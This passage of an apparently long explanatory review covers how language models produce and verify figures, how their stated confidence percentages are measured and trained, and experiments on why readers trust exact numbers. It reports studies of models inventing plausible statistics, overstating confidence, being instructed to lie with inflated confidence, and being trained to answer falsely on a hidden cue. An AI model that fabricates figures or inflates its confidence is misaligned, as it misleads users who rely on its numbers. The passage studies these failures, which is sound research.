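These percentages presumably count individual figures, because 34 percent of ten prompts is not a whole number. A complete table would have 56 figures, one per year for seven countries over eight years. The effective sample is smaller than the number of figures suggests, because replies within one conversation can repeat one another's errors. Loading the right publication did not ensure correct figures, but the last group had only five prompts, too few to show that loading it made the answers worse.

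The paper's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *StatGPT*, describes such figures as dangerously "reasonable". If a model gave a growth rate of 1.9 percent instead of 1.6, most readers would see nothing odd and have no reason to check it.

The test counted wrong figures, whether or not they were invented. The IMF revises its estimates and forecasts between editions, so some of the wrong figures may have been correct in an earlier edition, like ChatGPT's figures for 1973. Counting the invented figures would require checking whether each one had a source in what the model had read. Neither the IMF's researchers nor the Market Research Society reported such a count. Each test also relied on a single question about economic growth, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often models err in everyday use.

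### Tying each figure to a source

Tebrake and colleagues propose taking figures from an official statistical agency's records instead of from the language model. Their system, also called StatGPT, uses a language model to turn the user's question into a database query, which it sends to the agency. If a language model then writes the final answer, it can still miscopy the number.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) addresses this last step with a method that checks each figure just before it appears on the screen. First, a program retrieves the relevant records from a trusted database. Each record has an identifier and lists what was measured, the country or other entity, the period, the unit and the value. The model then writes its answer and tags each figure with the identifier of the record it came from. A separate program looks up that record and compares the two values.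 If they match under rules set in advance, the figure appears marked "verified". If they don't, it appears with a warning. A figure without a tag appears without a mark.

The display program adds the mark only after its own comparison. It ignores any "verified" or tick that the model might write next to an invented figure.

The rules can be strict or loose. An exact rule requires the displayed value $\hat v$ to equal the stored value $v^*$, which Solatorio suggests for drug doses. Another rule accepts changes of scale, so that "5K" matches 5,000. A tolerance rule accepts a figure if

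$$|\hat v-v^*|\le\max(\delta,\ \rho\,|v^*|)$$

and the text contains a word such as "about". Here $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $\rho$ is a margin relative to the stored value. For a town of 31,000 people and a relative margin of 5 percent, "about 32,000" would pass. "32,000" alone would fail, because it lacks the hedge, and "about 48,317" would fail because it is too far off.

The rounding rule accepts a figure if it and the stored value are equal after both have been rounded to $d$ decimal places:

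$$\text{round}_d(\hat v)=\text{round}_d(v^*)$$

Solatorio gives the example of economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, which was 5.7 percent. With rounding to whole numbers, the rule accepts "6%". As written, it also accepts the wrong figure "6.4%", because 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. The rule must also require that the displayed figure has no more decimals than it allows.

The exact rule has the opposite problem. In a sample run, the database held the Philippine growth rate as 5.69201612823412 percent. The model wrote "5.69%", a sensible rounding, and received a warning because the values were not identical. It would have received the mark for writing all 14 decimals, although no statistical office can measure an economy that precisely. PCN checks whether a figure matches its source, but not whether all the digits in the source are justified.

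The method also depends on the quality of the records. If the database had held the unrevised figures for 1973, ChatGPT's answer would have passed. A record can name the version of the data, so a careful reader could notice the error, but the comparison would not catch it. The comparison also does not check the words around a figure. A model could copy a second-quarter figure correctly, tag it with the right record and describe it as the third quarter's.

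Solatorio supports the method with proofs and a working example. The proofs show that the program never marks a figure as verified unless it matches a record under the chosen rule. They don't show that models will tag their figures reliably, and Solatorio calls for more testing of this. A correct figure without a tag looks the same as an invented one. Solatorio also leaves open how users respond to the marks. The benefit depends on readers treating an unmarked figure with caution, but they may keep reading without questioning it, as they do now.

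PCN could have checked the Tokyo answer if the chatbot had been able to query a clock. Without a clock, there would be no record to check the answer against, and "3:47 PM" would appear without a mark. PCN cannot yet check the cosine because it covers only single values stored in a database. Solatorio suggests extending it to ratios and totals by having a program repeat the calculation from verified figures. That would expose an average that nobody had computed. It would not help with a "weighted risk score of 7.4" whose weights nobody chose, or with a model's statement that it is 87 percent confident, because no database holds a value to compare them with.

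## Tests of the confidence percentages that models report

Testing a confidence percentage takes a large sample of answers, especially to establish whether the last digit is meaningful. To show that answers labelled "87%" are right between 85 and 89 percent of the time, a tester would have to check about 1,100 of them.

### How researchers ask for a percentage and score it

Researchers usually ask the model to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added to each multiple-choice question a request for an answer from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100. Other researchers ask for the number in a separate step after the answer, or have the model choose from ten labelled categories instead of giving any percentage it likes.

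Suppose a model labels 100 answers "95%" and 70 of them are right. The calibration gap, which is average stated confidence minus the share of right answers, is 25 percentage points. The Brier score counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the distance from the stated confidence, and averages the results. Lower is better:

$$0.70\times(0.95-1)^2+0.30\times(0.95-0)^2\approx0.27$$

If the model had written "70%" every time, it would have scored 0.21. The difference of about 0.06 is the square of the 25-point gap.

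If a model labels each of 100 answers "70%" and gets 70 right, its labels are accurate on average but don't help a reader decide which answers to trust. Suppose instead that it labels 60 answers "90%", of which 54 are right, and 40 answers "40%", of which 16 are right. It still gets 70 right and has no calibration gap, but its Brier score falls to 0.15 because the labels separate better answers from worse ones.

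Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, or AUC for short. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher percentage than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 if every answer has the same percentage, 0.79 for the two percentages in the example, and 1 for perfect separation. Only the order matters, so the model would still get 0.79 if it wrote "99%" and "98%" instead of "90%" and "40%".

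Many studies also report the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, often into ten bands, and find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average these differences, weighting each band by its number of answers. Using absolute differences prevents overconfidence in one band from cancelling underconfidence in another.

### Early findings and round numbers

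Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage, using its measured accuracy as the target. One of their sample prompts correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400 and gives the confidence as 19 percent. That figure comes from the model's measured accuracy, though it looks absurd for such an easy sum.

Later researchers asked models for percentages without giving them special training. In one method from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023), the model gives several guesses in a single reply, each with its own probability. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Tian and colleagues' main result was that, after feedback training, the percentages that models wrote were better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers. Xiong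 and colleagues then studied a wider range of prompts and, according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, found that stated confidence was often too high, although more capable models tended to do better.

The percentages also cluster on round values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the numbers that two open models were most likely to write when asked for their confidence. Multiples of five accounted for 92 percent of the probability in Llama 4 Maverick and 94 percent in Qwen3-235B. The paper attributes the clustering to how often round numbers appear in training text, and cites a correlation of more than 0.9 between these probabilities and the round numbers that the models wrote. But models pick their words from these probabilities, so the correlation should be high whatever causes the clustering.

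Rounding to the nearest five does little harm, because it moves a percentage by at most 2.5 points and adds less than 0.001 to the Brier score of a calibrated model. Clustering near the top of the scale is more serious. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three small open models. The models gave fewer than 5 percent of the answers a confidence below 50 percent, and their confidence in wrong answers also clustered at high values.

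A written percentage can also leave out information. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that "95%" is one sample from the range of numbers the model might have written. It recommends also using the probabilities the model assigned to the digits, which a reader of a chat window doesn't see.

### Results for recent commercial models

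ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three times each on 200 unpublished questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the position of words in famous books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on 1 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with 70.5 percent of answers right. That is half the score of someone who is right equally often and always writes "70%", so the volunteer's numbers clearly distinguished good answers from bad ones.

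Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 percent of questions correctly. If it had written "83%" every time, it would have scored about 0.143, so its percentages were informative too. Part of that information may only reflect which kinds of question are hard. A model could score well by giving high percentages for arithmetic and low ones for questions about kiosks, even if it couldn't tell a good calculation from a bad one.

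Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected Brier score for guessing at random among four options and writing "25%" each time. A model can report accurate percentages and still score worse than this, as the "70%" in the worked example does at 0.21. The Brier score depends on how many answers are right as well as on how accurate the percentages are, and it is easy to give an accurate percentage for a pure guess. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed more clearly, scoring 0.367 when writing "50%" on every answer would have scored 0.25.

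Models were sometimes underconfident. On the supposedly unknowable questions, they tended to write "25%" but were right far more often. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across tests of different difficulty. Models were overconfident on average, and most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. This would happen if the percentages they reported changed too little with difficulty. For example, a model that always writes "85%" is overconfident when it gets 60 percent right and underconfident when it gets 95 percent right.

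### Are models most confident when they invent?

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) make the much stronger claim that models report their highest confidence when fabricating. They tested four small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Half of their 200 questions had known answers. The rest invited invented answers by asking about fictional people, made-up diseases, future events and the like. The AUC of self-reported confidence ranged from 0.28 to 0.36.

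An AUC of 0.28 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence percentage only 28 percent of the time. Such percentages would be misleading but still informative, because if the pattern were stable, a reader could trust the less confident answers instead, which would give an AUC of 0.72.

The evidence for the inversion is thin. The paper quotes the question "How confident are you in this answer?" but gives no scale for the reply and no results for individual models. Its detailed description of the methods includes answer length, hedging phrases and word probabilities among the signals collected, but not self-reported confidence.

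The methods also describe AUC as comparing answerable with unanswerable questions, which is different from comparing right with wrong answers. Refusing an unanswerable question counts as correct, and a model can rightly be very confident in a refusal. The models handled 75.8 percent of the 800 cases correctly. Even if they answered all 400 answerable questions correctly, they must also have handled more than half of the unanswerable ones correctly. If Mason and Anand used this comparison for self-reported confidence, part of the inversion could come from models that were rightly sure they should not answer.

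### What the percentage reflects

Stated confidence may measure how likely a model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this at Google DeepMind in two steps. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about the second step. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know".

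Four models, including GPT-4o, answered questions without written reasoning. The numerical confidence they reported separated right from wrong answers only weakly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. The probability each model assigned to its chosen option separated them better, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80. Across eight models, four sets of questions and several ways of asking, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average.

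That difference could arise even if the number reflected only evidence. A weather forecaster's stated chance of rain may predict whether the forecaster takes an umbrella better than it predicts rain, because the same estimate drives the decision. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. For ratings on a ten-category scale, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran also found that in Gemma 4, an open Google model, the internal state just after an answer predicted the later decision much better than it predicted correctness, and that altering this state shifted the decision.

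This supports Kumaran's account for models that answer directly. The support is weaker for the four models that reasoned in writing first. The test depends on option probabilities being a good measure of the evidence, but in four of the seven comparisons available for those models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the option probabilities did.

The confidence a model reports also depends on how the question is worded. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be true ("belief") and how firmly they could defend it if challenged ("commitment"). They instructed three open models to state a falsehood plainly, to make it look honest, or to also report the highest confidence they could justify. The table gives average ratings on MASK, one of the three test sets, for answers that a monitoring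 model judged deceptive.

| Instruction | Qwen3-32B commitment | Qwen3-32B belief | GPT-OSS-20B commitment | GPT-OSS-20B belief | GLM-4.7-Flash commitment | GLM-4.7-Flash belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain falsehood | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Credible falsehood | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Inflated falsehood | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

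On another test set, Qwen's commitment reached 0.85 for inflated falsehoods while its belief stayed at 0.05. The ratings came from ten categories, with the lowest counted as 0.05, so belief was often at the bottom of the scale.

The rise in commitment is unsurprising, since the last instruction asked for high confidence, but it shows that a prompt can raise a confidence rating without new evidence. The low belief might also be a result of the instruction to lie, so Asad and colleagues showed the models the same answers in a new conversation without that instruction. Belief often rose on two of the test sets, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

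Models instructed to answer falsely are a poor guide to unintended mistakes. Other researchers had trained models to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever an irrelevant cue appeared, such as a woman's name. These models are a closer comparison because nothing in the prompt told them to answer falsely. Two of them gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For one of the two, neither rating separated false answers from true ones better than chance. Asking a model whether its answer is true can therefore expose a falsehood it was told to produce, but may fail when training has taught it the error.

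### Where the numbers do carry information

Open research problems are a demanding test because a model cannot have memorised their solutions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, although it had excluded the problems it rated least promising. If about half the attempts succeeded, the margin of error would be about ±0.11, which still leaves the result above chance. An AUROC measures whether higher percentages tended to go with success, not whether the percentages were accurate.

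Results for easier questions vary by model and subject. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.751 for a Gemini model on medical questions. It also reports that when Claude rated the same question repeatedly, its confidence ratings typically varied by about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, but by about 13 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A rating of 87% is falsely precise if it could as easily have been 74% or 100%, even if such ratings are informative on average.

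### Training with a scoring rule

Mason and Anand argue that if a model outputs only text, no training signal could teach it to match its confidence to its accuracy. Their proof assumes that the supervisor cannot check the answers. When a program can check them, training can directly reward percentages that match the model's accuracy.

Damani and colleagues do this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

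$$R=z-(q-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The average reward is highest when $q=p$, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. In the worked example, reporting 95% gives an average reward of 0.43 and reporting 70% gives 0.49, while ordinary right-or-wrong training would give 0.70 in both cases. With honest confidence the average reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

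A scoring rule with a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one lacks this second property, because a model could score higher by giving wrong answers on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly labelled "50%", would score about −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, labelled "0%", would score 0.

RLCR corrects the confidence percentage a model gives for an answer but does not make the answer less specific. A guessed birthday with a 1 percent chance of being right still earns an average reward slightly above zero if the model reports 1 percent confidence.

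Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each came with ten paragraphs of text. They sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs. They then tested the model on the same kind of question and on six unfamiliar sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Training | Right, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Right, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
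|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model in the middle row performed as one would expect of a model that writes "100%" on everything. It got 37 percent of the familiar questions wrong, its calibration error was 0.37, and its labels did not separate right answers from wrong ones. RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it roughly halved the error, but the remaining average of 21 points is almost as large as the gap in the worked example. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this error is often still high, and that the model may give high confidence to several answers that contradict one another.

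Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty only slightly lowered its error on unfamiliar questions, from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Low calibration error can also make RLCR look more effective than it is. On familiar questions, it improved the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. Reporting 62% confidence in every answer would have brought the score to about 0.235, so most of the gain could have come from learning the average success rate.

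Wang and colleagues found this problem in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which they trained with RLCR on mathematics. Calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, but average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower. They attribute this to the training, which can reward only the numbers that a model writes. A model that almost never writes "30%" therefore gets little chance to learn when 30% would be right. Damani and colleagues may have had better results partly because a missing paragraph is a visible sign that an answer is doubtful.

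Wang and colleagues propose teaching the model to report a wider range of confidence percentages before RLCR begins. They have the model answer each question 50 times, then give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100 percent if the answer is right, or 0 percent if it is wrong. If the model succeeds 30 times out of 50, its right answers get a target of 80 percent and its wrong ones 30 percent, which average to its 60 percent success rate across the 50 answers. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target. They report that, across 16 tests, this improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five training methods they tried.

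Other successors include *ConfTuner* (2025), which applies a version of the Brier score directly to the probabilities that a model assigns to confidence words, and *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning. All these methods need questions with checkable answers. Later feedback training could undo the improvement if the reward model favoured high confidence scores.

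### Badly calibrated figures and figures with no basis

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated confidence is just generated text, because a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they express it. This is a fair warning about untrained percentages. The percentages from RLCR are also generated text, but the model has been trained to report them using checked answers.

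A badly calibrated confidence percentage can still be useful to someone who has a record of which answers were right. If answers labelled "95%" are right 70 percent of the time and answers labelled "80%" are right 40 percent of the time, they can replace each label with the observed rate. This correction works only for similar questions, because overconfidence changes with difficulty. Someone who sees a single "95%" in a chat has no such record.

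Other figures have no connection to whether the answer is right. On one of Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98 percent of its answers, although all four models in that comparison got fewer than half the questions right. Replacing every "100%" with the model's average accuracy on the test would remove the calibration error, but right and wrong answers would still have the same number, so readers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

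A record of results could not correct the supplier's "weighted risk score of 7.4" even in this limited way, because the score doesn't predict a defined event. No outcome could prove it right or wrong, so a scoring rule would have nothing to compare it with.

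## Experiments on readers: when exact numbers are believed more

A person who asks a chatbot about a small town and reads "48,317 residents" may think the chatbot sounds sure of itself (perceived confidence), expect the true population to be close to 48,317 (perceived accuracy), and act on the figure, for example by copying it into a business plan (reliance). These reactions do not always occur together. A reader may distrust a chatbot because it sounds confident, or may use a doubtful figure because nothing better is available. Most of the experiments measured only one of the three reactions, and the older ones mostly tested figures given by people.

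### Exact answers seem surer and closer to the truth

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) showed 187 undergraduates ten questions with answers that other people had supposedly given, and asked how confident each of those people was. Some answers were exact, such as "2,611 miles", and others were rounded, such as "2,600 miles". The students judged people who used more significant digits to be more confident, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more trust from clients* (2013). The Association for Psychological Science gives another pair of answers from this experiment, "20.85 miles" and "21 miles". Listeners don't normally take 21 as an approximation, so extra digits may suggest confidence even when the alternative isn't a round number.

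The students' inference was reasonable when applied to human speakers. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that, when people made estimates under uncertainty, estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate. People who gave such estimates also tended to report more confidence. The number of significant figures gave information about accuracy beyond what the confidence ratings provided.

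Readers can find a speaker confident without believing the answer, so measuring perceived accuracy requires a separate question about how far off the number might be. In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) asked people for a best and a worst case. On a university campus, 267 people imagined that their car needed a complicated repair, which the dealership expected to take "1 month", "30 days" or "31 days". People who heard "1 month" left an average of 24.8 days between the earliest and latest dates they thought possible, compared with 20.6 days for "30 days" and 20.3 days for "31 days".

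Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread among participants. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here $d$ was about 0.3, assuming the three groups were equal in size.

In a second version, 90 students read an announcement about a construction project and circled the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. They left a window of 140 days when the announcement gave the duration as "1 year", 105 days for "12 months" and 84 days for "52 weeks". Each student saw only one wording, so the effect doesn't depend on students comparing an exact answer with a rough one.

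In the repair experiment, the finer unit narrowed the window, and 30 worked as well as 31 even though 30 is round. These results therefore apply more directly to differences in granularity, such as naming a day instead of a season, than to extra digits in a population figure.

### Choosing and using exact advice

In their second experiment, Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues paid 163 people to play a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which players guess what items cost. The players saw suggestions from audience members, such as "$60" or "$63", and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more exact suggestions.

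Part of this preference may be specific to prices. Few shops charge exactly $60, so "$63" could look like a guess by someone who knows the product. Players also compared several advisers, which makes a difference in exactness easier to notice than in a single answer. Their choice of adviser doesn't show how much they would have changed their own guesses.

In *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, Schultze and Loschelder (2020) ran a preregistered experiment with 195 participants to test whether people follow more exact advice more closely. One hypothesis was that people follow advice more closely the more exact it is. The other was that they do so only up to a point, and follow it less once it becomes absurdly exact.

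The results weakly favoured the first hypothesis. More precision did not reduce advice taking, but not every extra step of precision increased it, a pattern Schultze and Loschelder call monotone but not strongly monotone. Participants who thought better of the advice also followed it more, and perceived quality statistically accounted for the effect of precision. This fits the theory that readers treat digits as a sign of knowledge, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers varied only the precision of the advice, and something else could have affected both perceived quality and advice taking.

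### Readers who know the subject

Most of the evidence on how exact numbers influence people's own estimates comes from studies of prices. Buyers tend to make offers near the asking price, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and the effect is usually stronger when the price is exact than when it is round. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) counted 49 earlier published studies of this question, all of which found that more precise numbers had a stronger anchoring effect.

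So many successes are good evidence that the effect exists, but a perfect record is hard to believe. If each study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the chance of all 49 succeeding would be about 2 in 100,000. Some failures probably went unpublished, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

Nearly all the participants in those studies were amateurs. Loschelder and colleagues therefore ran five experiments with 1,320 people, including professionals who knew the market. In the first, 223 real-estate agents and 230 people from other occupations read a detailed listing for a house and stated the most they would pay. The asking price was €980,000 in the roundest version and either €978,781.63 or €981,218.37 in the most exact one, with five steps in between. The fitted curves imply these average maximum prices, to the nearest €10,000:

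| Exact digits in the asking price | Amateurs | Real-estate agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €600,000 | €640,000 |
| 5 | €690,000 | €720,000 |
| 8 | €780,000 | €620,000 |

Amateurs would pay about €180,000 more for a house priced to the cent than for one with a round price, although every exact asking price was within about €1,200 of the round one. The margin of error on that increase is nearly half its size, and precision explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the amateurs' answers. The most that agents would pay rose until the price had about five exact digits and then fell. The two groups' overall trends clearly differed, but the evidence that their curves had different shapes just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

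Participants also rated the seller's competence, including whether the seller knew what the property was worth. Amateurs rated sellers with more exact prices as more competent. Agents did so only up to a point, and their ratings accounted for the rise and fall in what they would pay. But agents know both how to negotiate and what houses cost, and *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* points out that either kind of knowledge could make them suspicious. The difference matters for chatbots because a frequent user may recognise overly exact answers in general without knowing anything about the town in question.

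Very exact prices did not backfire with experts when the seller explained them. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *$384,961.42 for a House?*, car salespeople saw a very exact price with the explanation that it took into account recent inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. They were willing to pay as much as for a moderately exact price, and thought the seller more competent than when there was no explanation.

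Chatbots can write an explanation as easily as a number. A reply that assigns a supplier a "weighted risk score of 7.41" and lists four plausible factors might satisfy a purchasing manager who would have questioned the score on its own. The car experiment doesn't test this directly, because the scratch and the inspections were sensible reasons to adjust a price. But the salespeople knew about them only from what the seller wrote in the offer.

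Readers can also be suspicious without being experts. In two further experiments, Zhang and Schwarz gave people reason to doubt either the speaker's knowledge of the subject or the speaker's trustworthiness. Using a finer unit then made no difference to how accurate the estimate seemed, as Grice's account of conversation would predict.

### Favourable impressions and memory

An exact number can be credible and still make a worse impression. *Consumers prefer round numbers even when the specific number is better news* (2020), a university press release, describes research by Gaurav Jain and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants across six data sets. People rated things less favourably when a description used an exact figure instead of a round one. For example, according to the release, a vaccine described as 91.27 percent effective would probably seem less effective than one described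 as 90 percent effective. Jain attributes this to people pausing at an unusual number and comparing it with an ideal such as 100 percent.

That experiment measured opinions of the thing described, not of whoever supplied the number. A reader could believe that a vaccine is 91.27 percent effective and still find the figure disappointing. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the experiments on confidence and accuracy, but it shows why "people prefer exact numbers" is too broad.

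Exact figures are also harder to remember. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) recruited 1,300 people to read three news excerpts containing six important numbers. Half the readers saw exact figures, such as 41,282 applicants, and half saw them rounded to one digit, such as 40,000. The researchers then asked them to recall the numbers and accepted any answer within 10 percent of the exact figure. Readers who saw rounded figures were more than 20 percentage points more likely to give an acceptable answer, even though they were judged against exact figures they had never seen.

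The same researchers surveyed people on how much rounding they wanted, and the answers depended partly on how the number was written. For large numbers written with a word, as in "58.4 million", people generally preferred two or three leading digits. When the same numbers were written only in digits, as in "58,400,000", people wanted more exact digits as the numbers grew. People may therefore ask for more precision than they can remember.

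When a quantity is unfamiliar, a round number can make readers doubt a real measurement. Nguyen and colleagues recount that a survey team measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet but reported 29,002 so that nobody would think the team had rounded the figure.

### A meaningless equation

Readers may also trust a calculation that nobody carried out, such as a risk score with no weights behind it. The closest evidence is from *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), which tested whether a meaningless equation makes research look better.

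Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, recruited 200 Americans who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They read the summaries of two real papers, one on food sharing among the Meriam people of Australia's Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of each from 0 to 100. Eriksson added the same sentence to the first summary for half the participants and to the second for the other half. The sentence described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither summary concerned sequential effects, and the equation's symbols had no meaning in either.

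On average, the sentence raised a summary's rating by 4.7 points relative to the other summary. Given how much participants varied, that is a small effect ($d$ of about 0.2). It depended strongly on what they had studied:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
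| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The gains for the last two groups were statistically significant. People who had read more than 100 research reports showed at least as large an effect as those who had read between 10 and 100. Mathematical training might explain the difference between fields, but Eriksson notes that the experiment did not test this and that the groups may differ in other ways.

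He also cites an experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts, while neuroscientists rated them the same or lower. Numbers and equations may be just one example of technical material that impresses readers who cannot judge it.

Eriksson's participants rated the quality of research. He did not ask whether they believed its conclusions or would act on them, so the result is not strictly about perceived accuracy, or about reliance at all. An equation is also more intimidating than a score out of ten. Readers with no mathematics can still ask where the 7.4 came from, but many would not know what to ask about the equation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a chatbot reply with formulas and technical terms than about a single invented score.

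### Exact figures from machines

A later experiment by Zhang and Schwarz (2013) is the main reason to doubt that these findings extend to chatbots. They asked 112 people online to estimate what retailers pay for a DVD drive that sells for $29.75 or $30. When a retailer supplied the selling price, the estimates were $4.70 below the exact price but $8.20 below the round one, a large difference ($d=0.82$). When a computer program had apparently averaged the prices of three shops, the estimates were $8.10 below the exact price and $7.60 below the round one ($d=0.1$).

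Each version had only about 28 participants, so the margin of error around 0.1 is roughly 0.5 in either direction, and the study could have missed a moderate effect of the computer's exact price. An average of three prices would also normally include some cents, however little information the program had about DVD drives, so participants could learn nothing from the cents. A chatbot's reply is closer to what a person might say, because it answers a question in ordinary sentences and could as easily have contained "about 50,000" as "48,317".

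In the same paper, Zhang and Schwarz found that people also ignore exactness when it is irrelevant to the question. Participants learned that the basketball player ranked fifth in the league for shooting accuracy had made "50.2%" or "50%" of his shots. The exact figure raised their estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41.0 to 47.3 percent, but not their estimates for the player ranked 108th. A chatbot's exact figure may likewise have little effect on a reader who only needs to know whether a town is large or small.

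*When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) provides more direct evidence on AI. In five studies, consumers gave higher evaluations and reported stronger intentions to act when an AI system gave information in exact figures. In three of the studies, trust in the AI statistically accounted for this effect. The results suggest that people don't dismiss exact figures merely because a machine produced them, contrary to what the DVD experiment implies.

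The size of the effect also depended on the accuracy of the AI's information and the quality of the products it recommended, so consumers took other evidence into account when they had it. A chatbot user who asks about an unfamiliar town has no such evidence about the figure it gives, and may not know how often the chatbot is wrong. Stated intentions are also weaker evidence of reliance than choices with consequences, because participants risk nothing by saying they would follow a recommendation.

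Exact figures from AI can also have unwelcome effects for the seller. *When Precision Backfires* (2026) examines whether exact prices from an AI recommendation agent lead tourists to suspect price discrimination, meaning that a seller charges some customers more than others. The study takes into account how competent each tourist believes AI to be. Exact prices may backfire because an unusually exact price looks as if the system calculated it for that particular customer. If so, the tourist believes the calculation was real but objects to its purpose, and may consider the price unfair while still believing the figure is correct.

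In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su had 227 people read a conversation in which a chatbot gave advice on account security or on wearing a mask. The "supportive" replies expressed sympathy, and the "precise" ones used plain, orderly instructions. The precise style had only limited effects on trust in the chatbot's competence, but this is little evidence about extra digits, since "precise" didn't refer to numbers. Trust in the chatbot's competence and reliability best predicted whether people followed the advice, so anything that makes a chatbot seem competent could plausibly also increase reliance on it.

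### When machines give vaguer answers

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) found that vaguer answers can earn more trust than exact ones. Their experiment at IBM, with 148 people, used biographies written by ChatGPT in which human checkers had already labelled each fact as reliable or doubtful. They showed the biographies in five designs. One left the text unchanged, two used coloured highlights to mark either the doubtful or the reliable parts, and one deleted the doubtful parts. The fifth replaced the doubtful parts with vaguer statements. For example, "before moving to Paris in 1950" became "before moving to another country in the 1950s".

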